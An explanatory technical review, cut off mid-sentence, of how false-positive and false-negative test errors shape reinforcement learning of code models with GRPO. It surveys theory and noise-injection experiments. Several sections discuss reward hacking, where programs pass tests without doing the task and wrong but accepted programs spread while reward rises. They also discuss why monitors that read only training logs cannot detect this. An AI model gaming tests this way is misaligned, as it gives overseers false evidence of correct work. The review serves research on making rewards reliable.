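# How the strictness of test suites affects reinforcement learning for code

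## How test suites act as rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program decides whether an answer earns reward, rather than a person or a learned model of human preferences. For models that write code, that program is usually a test suite, which is a set of inputs and a way to check the output for each. The model writes a solution, a sandbox runs it on the inputs, and the solution earns reward if it passes. Because no human has to grade the solutions, the method can be applied to thousands of problems at once.

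A test suite checks a program on only a sample of inputs, so it can miss a bug and pass a wrong program. A faulty test can also fail a correct program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, notes that training amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes. How much it amplifies them depends on how the training update uses the reward.

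### The training loop

Most of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a model on mathematics. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares several answers to the same problem with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one iteration into four steps, which for code look like this:

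1. The policy (the model in training, seen as a distribution over the answers it may give) writes a group of programs for one problem. Each program is a rollout. Groups of 8, 16 and 64 all occur in published work.
2. The test harness, the code that runs programs against their tests and reports the result, gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
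4. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

Some teams use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. This makes no difference to GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The all-or-nothing rule matters more. DeepCoder, an open code model from 2025, earned a reward only when its program passed all sampled tests within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this keeps the model from learning to print memorised answers to the public tests. However, a shortcut that passes all the tests still earns full reward.

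With pass/fail rewards the advantage has a simple form. If the suite accepts k programs out of a group of G, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so:

- each accepted program gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k);
- each rejected program gets −√(k/(G − k)).

In a group of 16 with 8 accepted, each accepted program gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. If only one is accepted, it gets √15, or about 3.87, and the other 15 get about −0.26 each. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out this imbalance in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. They studied lucky guesses in mathematics and web search, not code, but the arithmetic holds for any pass/fail reward. If the only accepted program is wrong, the update pushes the policy towards it almost four times as hard as it would in a balanced group. The clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO gives little protection,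 because it limits how far a probability may move relative to the old policy but does not change the advantage. Late in training, the same formula can heavily penalise a correct program. If 15 of 16 programs pass and the suite wrongly rejects the last, that program gets −3.87.

### Groups that carry no signal

If every program in the group passes, or every program fails, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either set the advantage to zero or add a small constant to the denominator.) *ExTra* (2026) proves this and adds that if the training objective includes a KL penalty, which holds the policy near a reference model, only that term still acts. Learning therefore happens on problems with mixed results, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy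 Optimization* (2026) describes as a natural curriculum because these problems lie at the edge of what the policy can do.

Uniform groups hurt training enough that engineers design systems to avoid them. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling problems until the batch contains only groups with at least one pass and one failure. Adding this step to the system's other improvements raised accuracy on a mathematics contest from 42% to 50%.

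Test errors change which groups have uniform rewards. A problem drops out of training if its suite is so weak that every program passes or so faulty that none can. Problems the policy cannot yet solve are more troublesome. A perfect suite would give every program in the group a zero, which is harmless, but a single false positive creates a training signal that favors only a wrong program.

### The suite as a classifier

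Since a suite sorts programs into accepted and rejected, it is possible to grade it as one would grade a medical test. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTS*, treat testing as binary classification in just this way. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a false negative is a right program that they reject. The usual measures follow:

| Measure | Definition | Perfect suite |
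|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | right programs accepted ÷ all right programs | 1 |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | right programs rejected ÷ all right programs | 0 |
| True-negative rate (TNR) | wrong programs rejected ÷ all wrong programs | 1 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | wrong programs accepted ÷ all wrong programs | 0 |
| Precision | right programs accepted ÷ all programs accepted | 1 |
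| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 1 |

TPR and FNR add up to 1, as do TNR and FPR, so one rate from each pair is enough to calculate the first four rows and J. J is 0 for a suite that accepts correct and incorrect programs equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect programs more often. In the simplest theory of noisy rewards, the sign of J determines whether training helps or harms. Unlike the other measures, precision also depends on the proportion of programs that are correct.

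All of these measures need some outside judgement of which programs are right. Researchers usually rely on the verdicts of online contest sites or on official tests, but those can be wrong, so published error rates contain some error too. *CodeHacker* (2026), a system that generates tests to break accepted solutions, computes TPR against the original verdicts, so a low TPR may mean that the new test has exposed bugs the original judge missed. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, met the same ambiguity when they cleaned a large set of contest problems, because a new failure could point to an invalid test, a mislabelled solution or an unsuitable problem.

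### Strictness and validity

A test suite's strictness is the share of incorrect programs it rejects, also called its true negative rate (TNR). Strictness is separate from validity, which is whether the tests follow the problem statement, so that correct programs pass. People often call tests "better" or "harder" without saying whether strictness or validity has changed.

He and colleagues illustrate strictness with an algorithm that works on a rooted tree of n nodes and takes time proportional to n times the tree's depth. One example is a program that adds up the distances from every node to the root by walking each path in full. The depth of a randomly generated tree grows only with the logarithm of n, so for 100,000 nodes the program needs on the order of a million steps and finishes almost at once. It therefore passes any number of random tests. In a chain, where each node has a single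 child, the depth is n, so the program takes about five billion steps for 100,000 nodes and times out. If the problem demands an efficient solution, this program is wrong, but only a large and deliberately lopsided tree reveals the fault. Such programs are common in model output. Among the wrong programs that He and colleagues collected from three language models, 30% failed by exceeding the time limit.

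The chain is a strict and valid test, but a badly written generator might add an extra edge, and the input would no longer be a tree. A correct program that assumes a tree, as the problem statement promises, may then crash or print nonsense. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example from topological sorting, which orders items so that each comes after those it depends on. If the graph contains a cycle, no such order exists and the test has no right answer. They wrote programs to check inputs against the constraints in each problem statement and ran them on 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, a widely used set of contest problems. Only 67.1% of the tests met the constraints.

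A test suite can be invalid even when its inputs are fine. A graph without cycles, for example, may allow a huge number of correct orders, and a suite that stores one of them and compares text will reject the rest. Such problems need a checker, a small program that decides whether a given output is acceptable. CodeContests had no checkers. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 10,166 problems, using up to 100 right and 100 wrong human submissions for each. On more than 4,000 of them, the old tests rejected at least 90% of both the wrong programs and the right ones. These suites have a high TNR but a J close to zero, and in training they would produce many groups in which every program fails.

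When the reward requires a program to pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of accepted programs. The false positive rate (FPR) therefore falls or stays the same, while the false negative rate (FNR) rises or stays the same. A valid test doesn't change the FNR, because every correct program passes it by definition. But a single invalid test can reject every correct program, however good the other tests are. If each generated test had an independent 1% chance of being invalid, a suite of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one invalid test.

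Chambon and colleagues guarded against this when they added generated tests to their contest problems. They kept a new test only if human solutions agreed on its output, and they dropped tests that caused too many timeouts or exceptions.

A simpler safeguard is to run one known solution through the suite. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepCoder, found that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets gave null or misleading rewards and destabilised training. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This catches many invalid tests, but it can overlook a missing checker, because the official solution reproduces its own stored output. It also doesn't measure strictness, since even a suite with no tests would pass.

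### Two suites compared

A stricter test suite can be less valid, so choosing between suites often means choosing which kind of error to accept. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are correct. Suite A is lenient, with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 5%. Suite B is strict but less valid, with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 20%. The last two columns repeat the count for a stronger policy that gets 500 of the 1,000 programs right.

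| | A, 100 right | B, 100 right | A, 500 right | B, 500 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 95 | 80 | 475 | 400 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 90 | 18 | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 51% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Suite A has the higher J, while suite B has the higher precision. Under A, nearly half the rewards given to the weak policy go to wrong programs, but A also accepts more of the correct ones. J weights the two error rates equally, however common each type of program is, whereas precision also depends on the proportion of programs that are wrong. When nine in ten are wrong, even a small FPR produces many false positives.

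The gap in precision shrinks from about 30 points to about 7 as the policy improves, even though neither suite changes. B remains more precise than A because, for a given policy, precision depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is 9.5 for A and 40 for B. J depends on the difference between TPR and FPR.

If programs are sampled in groups of 16, errors are independent, and each program has a 10% chance of being right, suite B rejects the whole group about 19% of the time, against 4% for suite A, so B wastes more computation. A does worse on problems that the policy cannot solve. It accepts at least one of the 16 wrong programs 81% of the time, against 28% for B, and each such group pushes the policy towards a wrong program. Finding out which suite trains the better model therefore requires an experiment.

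### Errors the policy can learn

These rates don't show which programs the suite gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the program is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as a format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, but it can't learn to control random errors.

Timing can cause random errors. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged code on busy training machines, its speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. Under a tight time limit, a program whose timing varies that much could pass on one run and fail on the next.

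*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a suite with missing tests fails to catch the same bug on every run, so the same wrong program gets the same reward each time the policy writes it. Unlike random errors, this error does not average out over training. Zhang studied MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about 3 tests per task; an extended version has about 105.

A test suite's error rates also change during training, because the policy changes what it writes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker (one without reference answers, not a test suite) whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers grew stronger. A false positive rate measured on an earlier model's programs may therefore be a poor guide to the next training run. This is a problem for any adequacy metric, which is a measure of how good a suite is before anyone trains on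 it.

### What to measure in training

Test errors can affect several outcomes, including final accuracy and speed of learning. Final accuracy is the share of unseen problems that the trained model solves. Researchers usually report it as pass@1, the chance that one sampled program is correct (pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is), and often measure it on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of contest problems. Speed of learning is the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Most experiments stop after a fixed number of steps, so a run that errors have only slowed will also finish with lower accuracy, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

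The remaining outcome is how often reward hacking occurs, where a program earns reward by passing the tests without doing the intended task. A successful hack gets the same reward as a correct program, so researchers can't measure hacking from the training reward. They need to run stricter tests that weren't used for the reward, or have someone read the programs.

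## What theory predicts from false-positive and false-negative rates

Rad and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of GRPO that relates a suite's error rates to how fast a policy learns. The model tracks one quantity during training, the chance p that the policy's program for a given problem is wrong. It is a mean-field model, so it replaces random variation between groups with averages, as if every group were infinitely large and every update very small. It also assumes that the suite's errors are random.

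### An equation for the chance of a wrong program

The share of all programs that pass is q = TPR·(1 − p) + FPR·p, which equals TPR − J·p. Pass/fail rewards with mean q have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). The derivation then takes three steps:

1. GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ. On average a right program gets an advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a wrong one (FPR − q)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.
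2. An update acts on the log-odds of a wrong program, ln(p/(1 − p)). The average change is −η·p(1 − p)·J/σ, where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy writes right and wrong programs equally often, and zero when it writes only one kind.
3. A small change in the log-odds changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much.

Together these give

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

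where t counts updates. For a perfect suite J is 1 and σ is √(p(1 − p)), so the right-hand side becomes −η[p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Learning is then fastest on problems that the policy solves half the time. It stops at p = 1, because a policy that never writes a right program gives the update nothing to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues also analyze the case where there are several kinds of correct and incorrect programs. Having several kinds multiplies the speed of learning by a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the policy is on a few of them, but does not change the direction. When J is positive, the correct solution that starts out most common gradually displaces the other correct ones.

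### Rate, not fate

Every factor in the equation except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns to solve the problem.
- If J is 0, the average push is zero. In real training the policy still wanders at random, because each finite group is a small sample. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, and its size shrinks with the square root of the group size.
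- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. A suite that passes every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.3, so with enough training it should produce the same policy as a perfect suite.

Reaching a low error can take a great deal of training. Late in training, the remaining error shrinks as 4/(η²Jt²) if the suite has no false negatives, but only as √(FNR(1 − FNR))/(ηJt) if it has any. Cutting the remaining error to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as long with false negatives and 10 times as long without them. The difference comes from σ. When nearly all programs are right, a suite without false negatives rejects almost nothing, so σ is small and the few rejected programs get large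 negative advantages. A suite with false negatives also rejects some right programs, which keeps σ from shrinking, so the rare wrong program gets a smaller negative advantage.

In Rad and colleagues' training runs, false negatives did less harm than false positives at equal J. They cite these two laws to explain the result, but the laws predict the opposite, since the faster one applies to suites whose only errors are false positives. The speeds early in training explain the result better.

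### How much slower

Dividing the noisy speed by the clean speed at the same p gives

relative speed = J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ

Rad and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the ratio of noisy to clean speed is proportional to 1/J. This is inverted, since speed rises with J and time rises with 1/J. They also say that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. They are right that it needs more, but the estimate leaves out σ. It holds exactly if both error rates are 25% and the policy solves the problem half the time. If the policy solves it 12.8% of the time, J = 0.5 means about 1.5 times as many steps for the same small gain when all the errors are false negatives, and about 3 times as many when all are false positives. Some GRPO variants don't divide by the standard deviation, and for them the relative speed is J, as Gupta and Joshi also note.

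The table applies the formula to two suites with a J of 0.3. One has an FNR of 70% and no false positives, and the other has an FPR of 70% and no false negatives. The starting point of 12.8% is the accuracy of Rad and colleagues' model before training. All the figures are calculated, not measured, and show speed as a share of the speed with a perfect suite and the same group size.

| Share of programs that are right | False negatives only, very large groups | False positives only, very large groups | False negatives only, groups of 8 | False positives only, groups of 8 |
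|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 52% | 23% | 33% | 27% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% | 36% | 36% |
| 95% | 14% | 54% | 24% | 31% |

With very large groups, false negatives do much less harm than false positives when the policy is weak, and much more when it is strong. For the weak policy, the suite with false negatives passes only 3.8% of programs, all of them right. Because rewards are rare, σ is small, so GRPO scales each reward up. The suite with false positives passes 74% of programs, of which about five in six are wrong. For the strong policy, which writes correct programs 95% of the time, the suite with false positives rejects only wrong programs, while 93% of the programs that the suite with false negatives rejects are right.

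In the small groups used in practice, the lead of false negatives when 12.8% of programs are correct shrinks from 29 points to about 7. In a group of 8, the suite with false negatives gives no reward 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a perfect suite. The suite with false positives produces a uniform group only 9% of the time, nearly always because all 8 programs pass. The last two columns of the table account for these uniform groups. A group with k passes out of G moves the policy in proportion to √(k(G − k)), which is zero for a uniform group, and averaging over all possible k gives the expected speed.

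Resampling, as in DAPO, changes the comparison again. Each update then makes about 83% of the progress made with a perfect suite if the suite has false negatives, and about 20% if it has false positives. However, the suite with false negatives needs about 2.5 times as many sampled groups as a perfect one, so how harmful false negatives appear depends on whether progress is measured per update or per rollout.

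The formula also applies to the two suites from the previous section, lenient suite A (FPR 10%, FNR 5%) and strict suite B (FPR 2%, FNR 20%). With very large groups, when 10% of programs are right, B trains at 79% of clean speed and A at 66%. In groups of 16, B trains at 78% and A at 72%. When half the programs are right, A is faster with very large groups, at 85% to B's 79%. The switch happens when the policy solves about a third of its attempts. Under this model, neither the suite with the higher J (A) nor the suite with the higher precision (B) is better throughout training.

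### How a KL penalty lowers the endpoint

"Rate, not fate" holds only if nothing else pulls on the policy. Many training runs include a KL penalty towards a reference model, usually the model before training. In Rad and colleagues' equation the penalty adds a second term:

−β · p(1 − p) · [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p_ref/(1 − p_ref))]

Here β is the strength of the penalty and p_ref is the reference model's chance of writing a wrong program. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and this pull grows as the policy moves away, until it cancels the effect of the reward and learning stops. Test errors weaken the effect of the reward without changing the penalty, so the policy stops closer to the reference model.

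Suppose a reference model solves a problem 12.8% of the time, and the penalty is set so that training with a perfect suite would bring the policy to 90%. With the same penalty and a J of 0.3, the equation gives an endpoint of about 63% if all the errors are false negatives and about 74% if all are false positives. The endpoint is higher with false positives because both endpoints lie above 50%, where false positives slow learning less than false negatives do. More training would not raise either endpoint to 90%, as Gupta and Joshi also conclude. When J is negative, the penalty helps by stopping the policy short of total collapse.

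Rad and colleagues state that there is only one such balance point, which is true in this example but not in general, because the reward's push also fades as p approaches 1. With the same penalty, a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts has a second balance point near the start. Even with a perfect suite, training that starts from the reference model would stall there, with the policy solving the problem in about 0.2% of attempts.

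### Errors that share a cause

The equation assumes that each program in a group meets its own independent error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, worked out the opposite extreme, in which the whole group shares its errors. One random decision, with a probability equal to the FNR, determines whether the suite rejects all the right programs in the group. Another, with a probability equal to the FPR, determines whether it accepts all the wrong ones. A mixed group then has three possible fates:

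- If neither error occurs, the advantages are the same as with a perfect suite.
- If both occur, every advantage changes sign.
- If only one occurs, all the rewards are equal and the group teaches nothing.

On average, the advantages are multiplied by exactly J, whichever kind of error is more common, and halving J doubles the training time. Suites with the same J can still differ in how erratic the updates are. With an FNR of 70% and no false positives, 30% of mixed groups keep the correct advantages and none have them reversed, while with both rates at 35%, 42% keep them and 12% have them reversed.

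Errors in actual test suites probably fall between fully independent and fully shared across a group of programs. An invalid test can reject every correct program in a group, while timing noise may affect one program and not the next. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics checkers in which failures within groups of eight had a correlation of 0.53, though the shared difficulty of the problem may account for part of that.

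Clipping is another source of error in these predictions. Rad and colleagues show that it has no first-order effect when updates are very small, because it is never triggered. Plesner and colleagues point out that once clipping is triggered, multiplying the advantages by J no longer multiplies the update by J.

### Problems on which J differs

The model treats each problem separately, so J has to be positive on each problem, not only on average. Suppose J is 1 on half the problems and −0.4 on the other half. The average is 0.3, but the equation predicts improvement on the first half and decline on the second. In practice, all the problems share one set of weights, so what the policy learns on one may help or hurt it on another, an effect the equation leaves out.

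Error rates can differ widely between problems. Some CodeContests suites rejected nearly every program, right or wrong. Error rates can also vary with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The policy also writes few correct programs for hard problems, so wrongly rejecting one matters more.

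J can change during training. The equation allows for this because the direction of training at any point depends on the value of J at that point. If the suite's errors are systematic, J can fall substantially.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

A suite with a missing test always accepts the same wrong programs. Suppose 10% of a policy's programs are right, 9% contain a bug that the suite never catches, and the suite rejects the other 81%. The FPR is 10% and J is 0.9, so the equation for random errors predicts fast progress towards a perfect policy. But the right programs and the undetected wrong ones get the same reward, so the reward does not favour the right ones.

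Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this situation. They assume a fixed verifier with no false negatives and a policy that follows the exact gradient of its average reward. Let a be the share of programs that the suite accepts and h the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. The share of all programs that are right is then a(1 − h), and it changes at the rate

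(1 − h) · da/dt − a · dh/dt

The first term is the correctness gained because the suite accepts more programs. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted programs are wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if the second term exceeds the first at some moment. For example, if the suite accepts 50% of programs and 20% of those are wrong, 40% of all programs are right. If acceptance rises to 51%, correctness falls when the wrong share of accepted programs rises above about 21.6%.

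This condition mostly restates that correctness falls when its rate of change is negative. More importantly, under exact gradient ascent, reward strictly rises whenever correctness falls, so the training curve looks healthy while the policy gets worse.

Moya and colleagues find that two effects can make the wrong share grow. They call the first hack bias. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted programs. Hack bias never lowers the wrong share, and for a given gradient structure it strengthens as accepted errors become more common. The second effect, correctness-to-hack leakage, depends on how the model generalises. An update that makes right programs more likely relative to rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely relative to right programs. For instance, a model that learns to write the obvious solution to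 a problem might improve most at versions that miss edge cases the suite doesn't test. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the wrong share shrinks.

In the simplest case, a policy chooses among one right program, one accepted error and one rejected program. The log-odds of the error against the right program then change at a rate of (1 − a) times the difference between their probabilities, so the more common of the two gains on the other. The policy above starts with 10% right programs and 9% accepted errors. In this model, by the time the suite accepts 95% of its programs, 58% are right and 37% are accepted errors. If the policy instead starts with 9% right programs and 10% accepted errors, only 37% are right at that point.

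J starts at about 0.9 in both cases, so its initial value does not distinguish them. By the end it has fallen to about 0.12 in the first case, because most of the wrong programs that the suite could catch are gone. If a suite has no false negatives, J is also positive whenever the suite rejects at least one wrong program, so the sign rule for random errors would predict improvement in every case that Moya and colleagues study. In their demonstration, a small language model trained with GRPO on a digit-replacement task reached 99.4% acceptance but 2.2% correctness.

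The condition describes the policy at one moment, and the pressures on the policy can change during training. Sampling noise, GRPO's normalisation and optimisers such as Adam also make actual updates differ from the exact gradient. The theory therefore explains how incorrect programs that pass the tests can come to dominate, but doesn't predict how often this happens in practice.

### What the training record can reveal

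Moya and colleagues prove that logs alone cannot guarantee that a team will detect such a takeover, even if they contain every prompt, program, reward, gradient and set of weights. Their proof compares two worlds with the same test suite and the same random choices. Every accepted program is right in the first world, while some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the suite's results, so it runs identically in both worlds and leaves identical logs. Any monitor that reads only the logs must therefore raise its alarm equally often in both, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

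A pass rate of 74% could come from a perfect suite and a policy that is right 74% of the time, or from a suite with a false-positive rate of 70% and a policy that is right only 12.8% of the time.

Knowing that some accepted programs are wrong does not identify which ones. For any accepted program, the record is consistent with both a labeling in which it is correct and one in which it is wrong, and a monitor has at least a 50% chance of misjudging it under one of the two. Nor can any automatic correction based on the record alone be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct programs, because swapping the labels of these two groups reverses what the correction should do but leaves the record unchanged.

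A KL penalty is also subject to this limit. It bounds how far the share of accepted errors can move from its value in the reference model. For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty can hold back an improvement as easily as a decline.

These are worst-case results about monitors that know nothing about the task beyond the suite's verdicts. A reader who understands the problem statement can often see that a program is wrong, and an extra valid test can prove it, so both can add information that the record lacks. Moya and colleagues get such information from audits, which reveal whether particular accepted programs are right. Their method applies a correction that lowers the probability of the errors the audits find, leaving out the part of the correction that would slow the growth in acceptance. The guarantee requires the audits to cover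 every accepted error that the policy can produce, and the correction to be stronger than the reward's pull towards those errors. Partial audits can also work if the errors they find would move the correction in roughly the same direction as the errors they miss.

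## Experiments that corrupt test results at random

The error rates of a real test suite are hard to measure, so their effect on training is hard to determine. Some researchers avoid this problem by treating a suite as perfect and flipping some of its results at random before they become rewards. They choose the flip rates, so they know J exactly, and they can evaluate the trained model without flipping any results. Rad and colleagues used this method to check their equation at several values of J. Plesner and colleagues used it to compare different patterns of error at the same rate.

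### Independent flips at different values of J

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. After the tests ran on a program, a wrapper randomly flipped the pass/fail result according to the chosen FPR and FNR, separately for each rollout. They did five runs per setting, each lasting 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. After each run, the model wrote one answer to each of 594 unseen problems. Before training, it solved 12.8% of them.

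| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Share of the clean gain | Predicted speed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −158% | −8% |

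The values in the last column are calculated with the mean-field formula for groups of 8 and a policy that is right 12.8% of the time.

When J is positive, the formula predicts the order of the results correctly and their size fairly closely. It also predicts that false negatives do less harm than false positives at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues cite laws for this result that apply to late training, a stage these runs never reached. The difference is only 1.4 points, about eight problems out of 594, and their results table gives no spread across the five runs.

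The runs are too short to test whether noisy training ends at the same accuracy as clean training. Accuracy rose throughout training in every setting with a positive J, and even the policy trained without noise solved only about a fifth of the problems. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. The experiment therefore supports the claim that noise changes how fast a model learns (the "rate" in "rate, not fate"), but leaves open whether noise also changes its final accuracy.

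In the run with J = −0.1, the model got worse, as predicted, but much faster than expected. The formula predicts unlearning at about 8% of the speed of clean learning, yet the model lost nearly all its ability and ended up solving about one problem in 594. Rad and colleagues suggest that truncation contributed. A failing policy may write longer answers, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer over the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. Shared weights may also have contributed, because a policy that learns one general way to fail can apply it to every problem.

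### Four ways to flip a result

Rad and colleagues applied errors independently to each rollout, while Plesner and colleagues varied whether errors were independent between rollouts. They trained mainly two larger open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 exercises from MBPP and evaluated them on 90 others. Each exercise has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. An answer without a code block gets −0.25, and the noise never changes this penalty.

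With 16 rollouts per exercise, the results form a grid of 16 rows (rollouts) and 3 columns (tests). Plesner and colleagues flipped results in four ways, each with the same probability p:

- **Single result:** each of the 48 cells flips independently.
- **Whole rollout:** all three results for a program flip together.
- **Whole test:** one test's results flip for all 16 programs.
- **Whole group:** all 48 results flip together.

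In every case, each test result is wrong with probability p, so each test's FPR and FNR both equal p, and J is 1 − 2p. The cases differ only in how the errors are correlated. The table shows the best validation score (the mean reward under the unflipped tests) when p is 10%.

| What flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Whole test | 0.893 | 0.891 |
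| Whole rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group of rollouts lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while errors that struck rollouts separately lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. One run takes about 64 GPU-hours, so most of these settings have only one or two runs, and the exact differences are uncertain. In both models, though, the separate errors lowered performance more than the shared ones.

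### Why shared errors do less harm

Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage without changing its size. If A is the list of advantages without noise, the group produces A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p. The average is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20%, the average update therefore keeps 60% of its size and still points in the right direction. The 60% figure is exact when every answer contains a code block and clipping has no effect.

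All four kinds of noise change the average reward to p + (1 − 2p)r. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the corrupted group, which changes when rollouts are flipped independently. With pass/fail rewards, very large groups and p = 10%, a policy that is right 90% of the time keeps 62% of the clean signal when rollouts are flipped separately, compared with 80% when whole groups are flipped. If the policy is right 95% of the time, separate flips leave 50% of the signal, while whole-group flips still leave 80%.

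Groups in which every program earns the same reward add to the difference. Suppose all 16 programs pass every test. A whole-group flip makes them all fail, so the advantages stay at zero and the flip does no harm. If rollouts flip separately with p = 10%, at least one flips in 81% of such groups, and the update then penalises a correct program. If single test results flip instead, at least one of the 48 is wrong in more than 99% of such groups. Each error removes only a third of a program's reward, but dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the penalty. This may be why flipping single results did about as much damage as flipping whole rollouts.

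When a test's results are flipped for every program, the effect depends on whether the programs all had the same result. If all 16 programs pass the test, the flip lowers every reward by a third, and GRPO removes the change when it subtracts the mean reward.

### How much shared noise training tolerated

Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group noise in the most detail, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. The late score below is the average of the evaluations at steps 239 and 259, near the end of training. Using fixed steps avoids selecting a checkpoint from each run that scored high by chance. Before training, the model scored 0.487.

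| Chance of a flip | J | Late score | Difference from clean in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
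| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Up to 20% noise, the average drop in score stays below one point, although the intervals include drops of about three or four. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they cover variation between training runs but not the choice of the 90 exercises, each worth 1.1 points. At 40% noise the drop is clear, with a best pass@1 of 0.756, compared with 0.814 without noise. The best pass@16 was 0.894 in both cases, so the policy trained with this noise could still solve as many exercises given 16 attempts, but it solved them less reliably.

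This is far more tolerance than Rad and colleagues found. At J = 0.4, Qwen3 8B kept about 95% of the gain from its clean run, whereas Rad and colleagues' model kept 40% or less at J = 0.3. The pattern of errors explains some of the difference, and repetition probably explains more. Over 260 steps of 48 exercises, Plesner and colleagues' policy trained on each exercise about 33 times and generated more than 500 programs for it. Rad and colleagues' policy trained on each problem twice and generated 16 programs for it. Random errors have many more chances to cancel out over 500 programs, and the clean run has time to level off while the noisy runs catch up. The late scores at up to 30% noise match what "rate, not fate" predicts for a long run.

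Tolerance of noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the theory predicts slower learning at that level, where J is 0.4.

### False positives against false negatives

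Plesner and colleagues also ran Qwen3 8B with unequal error rates, combining FNRs and FPRs of 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 50% in 25 settings. As in their analysis of shared errors, each group had one random decision for false negatives and another for false positives. The best scores were:

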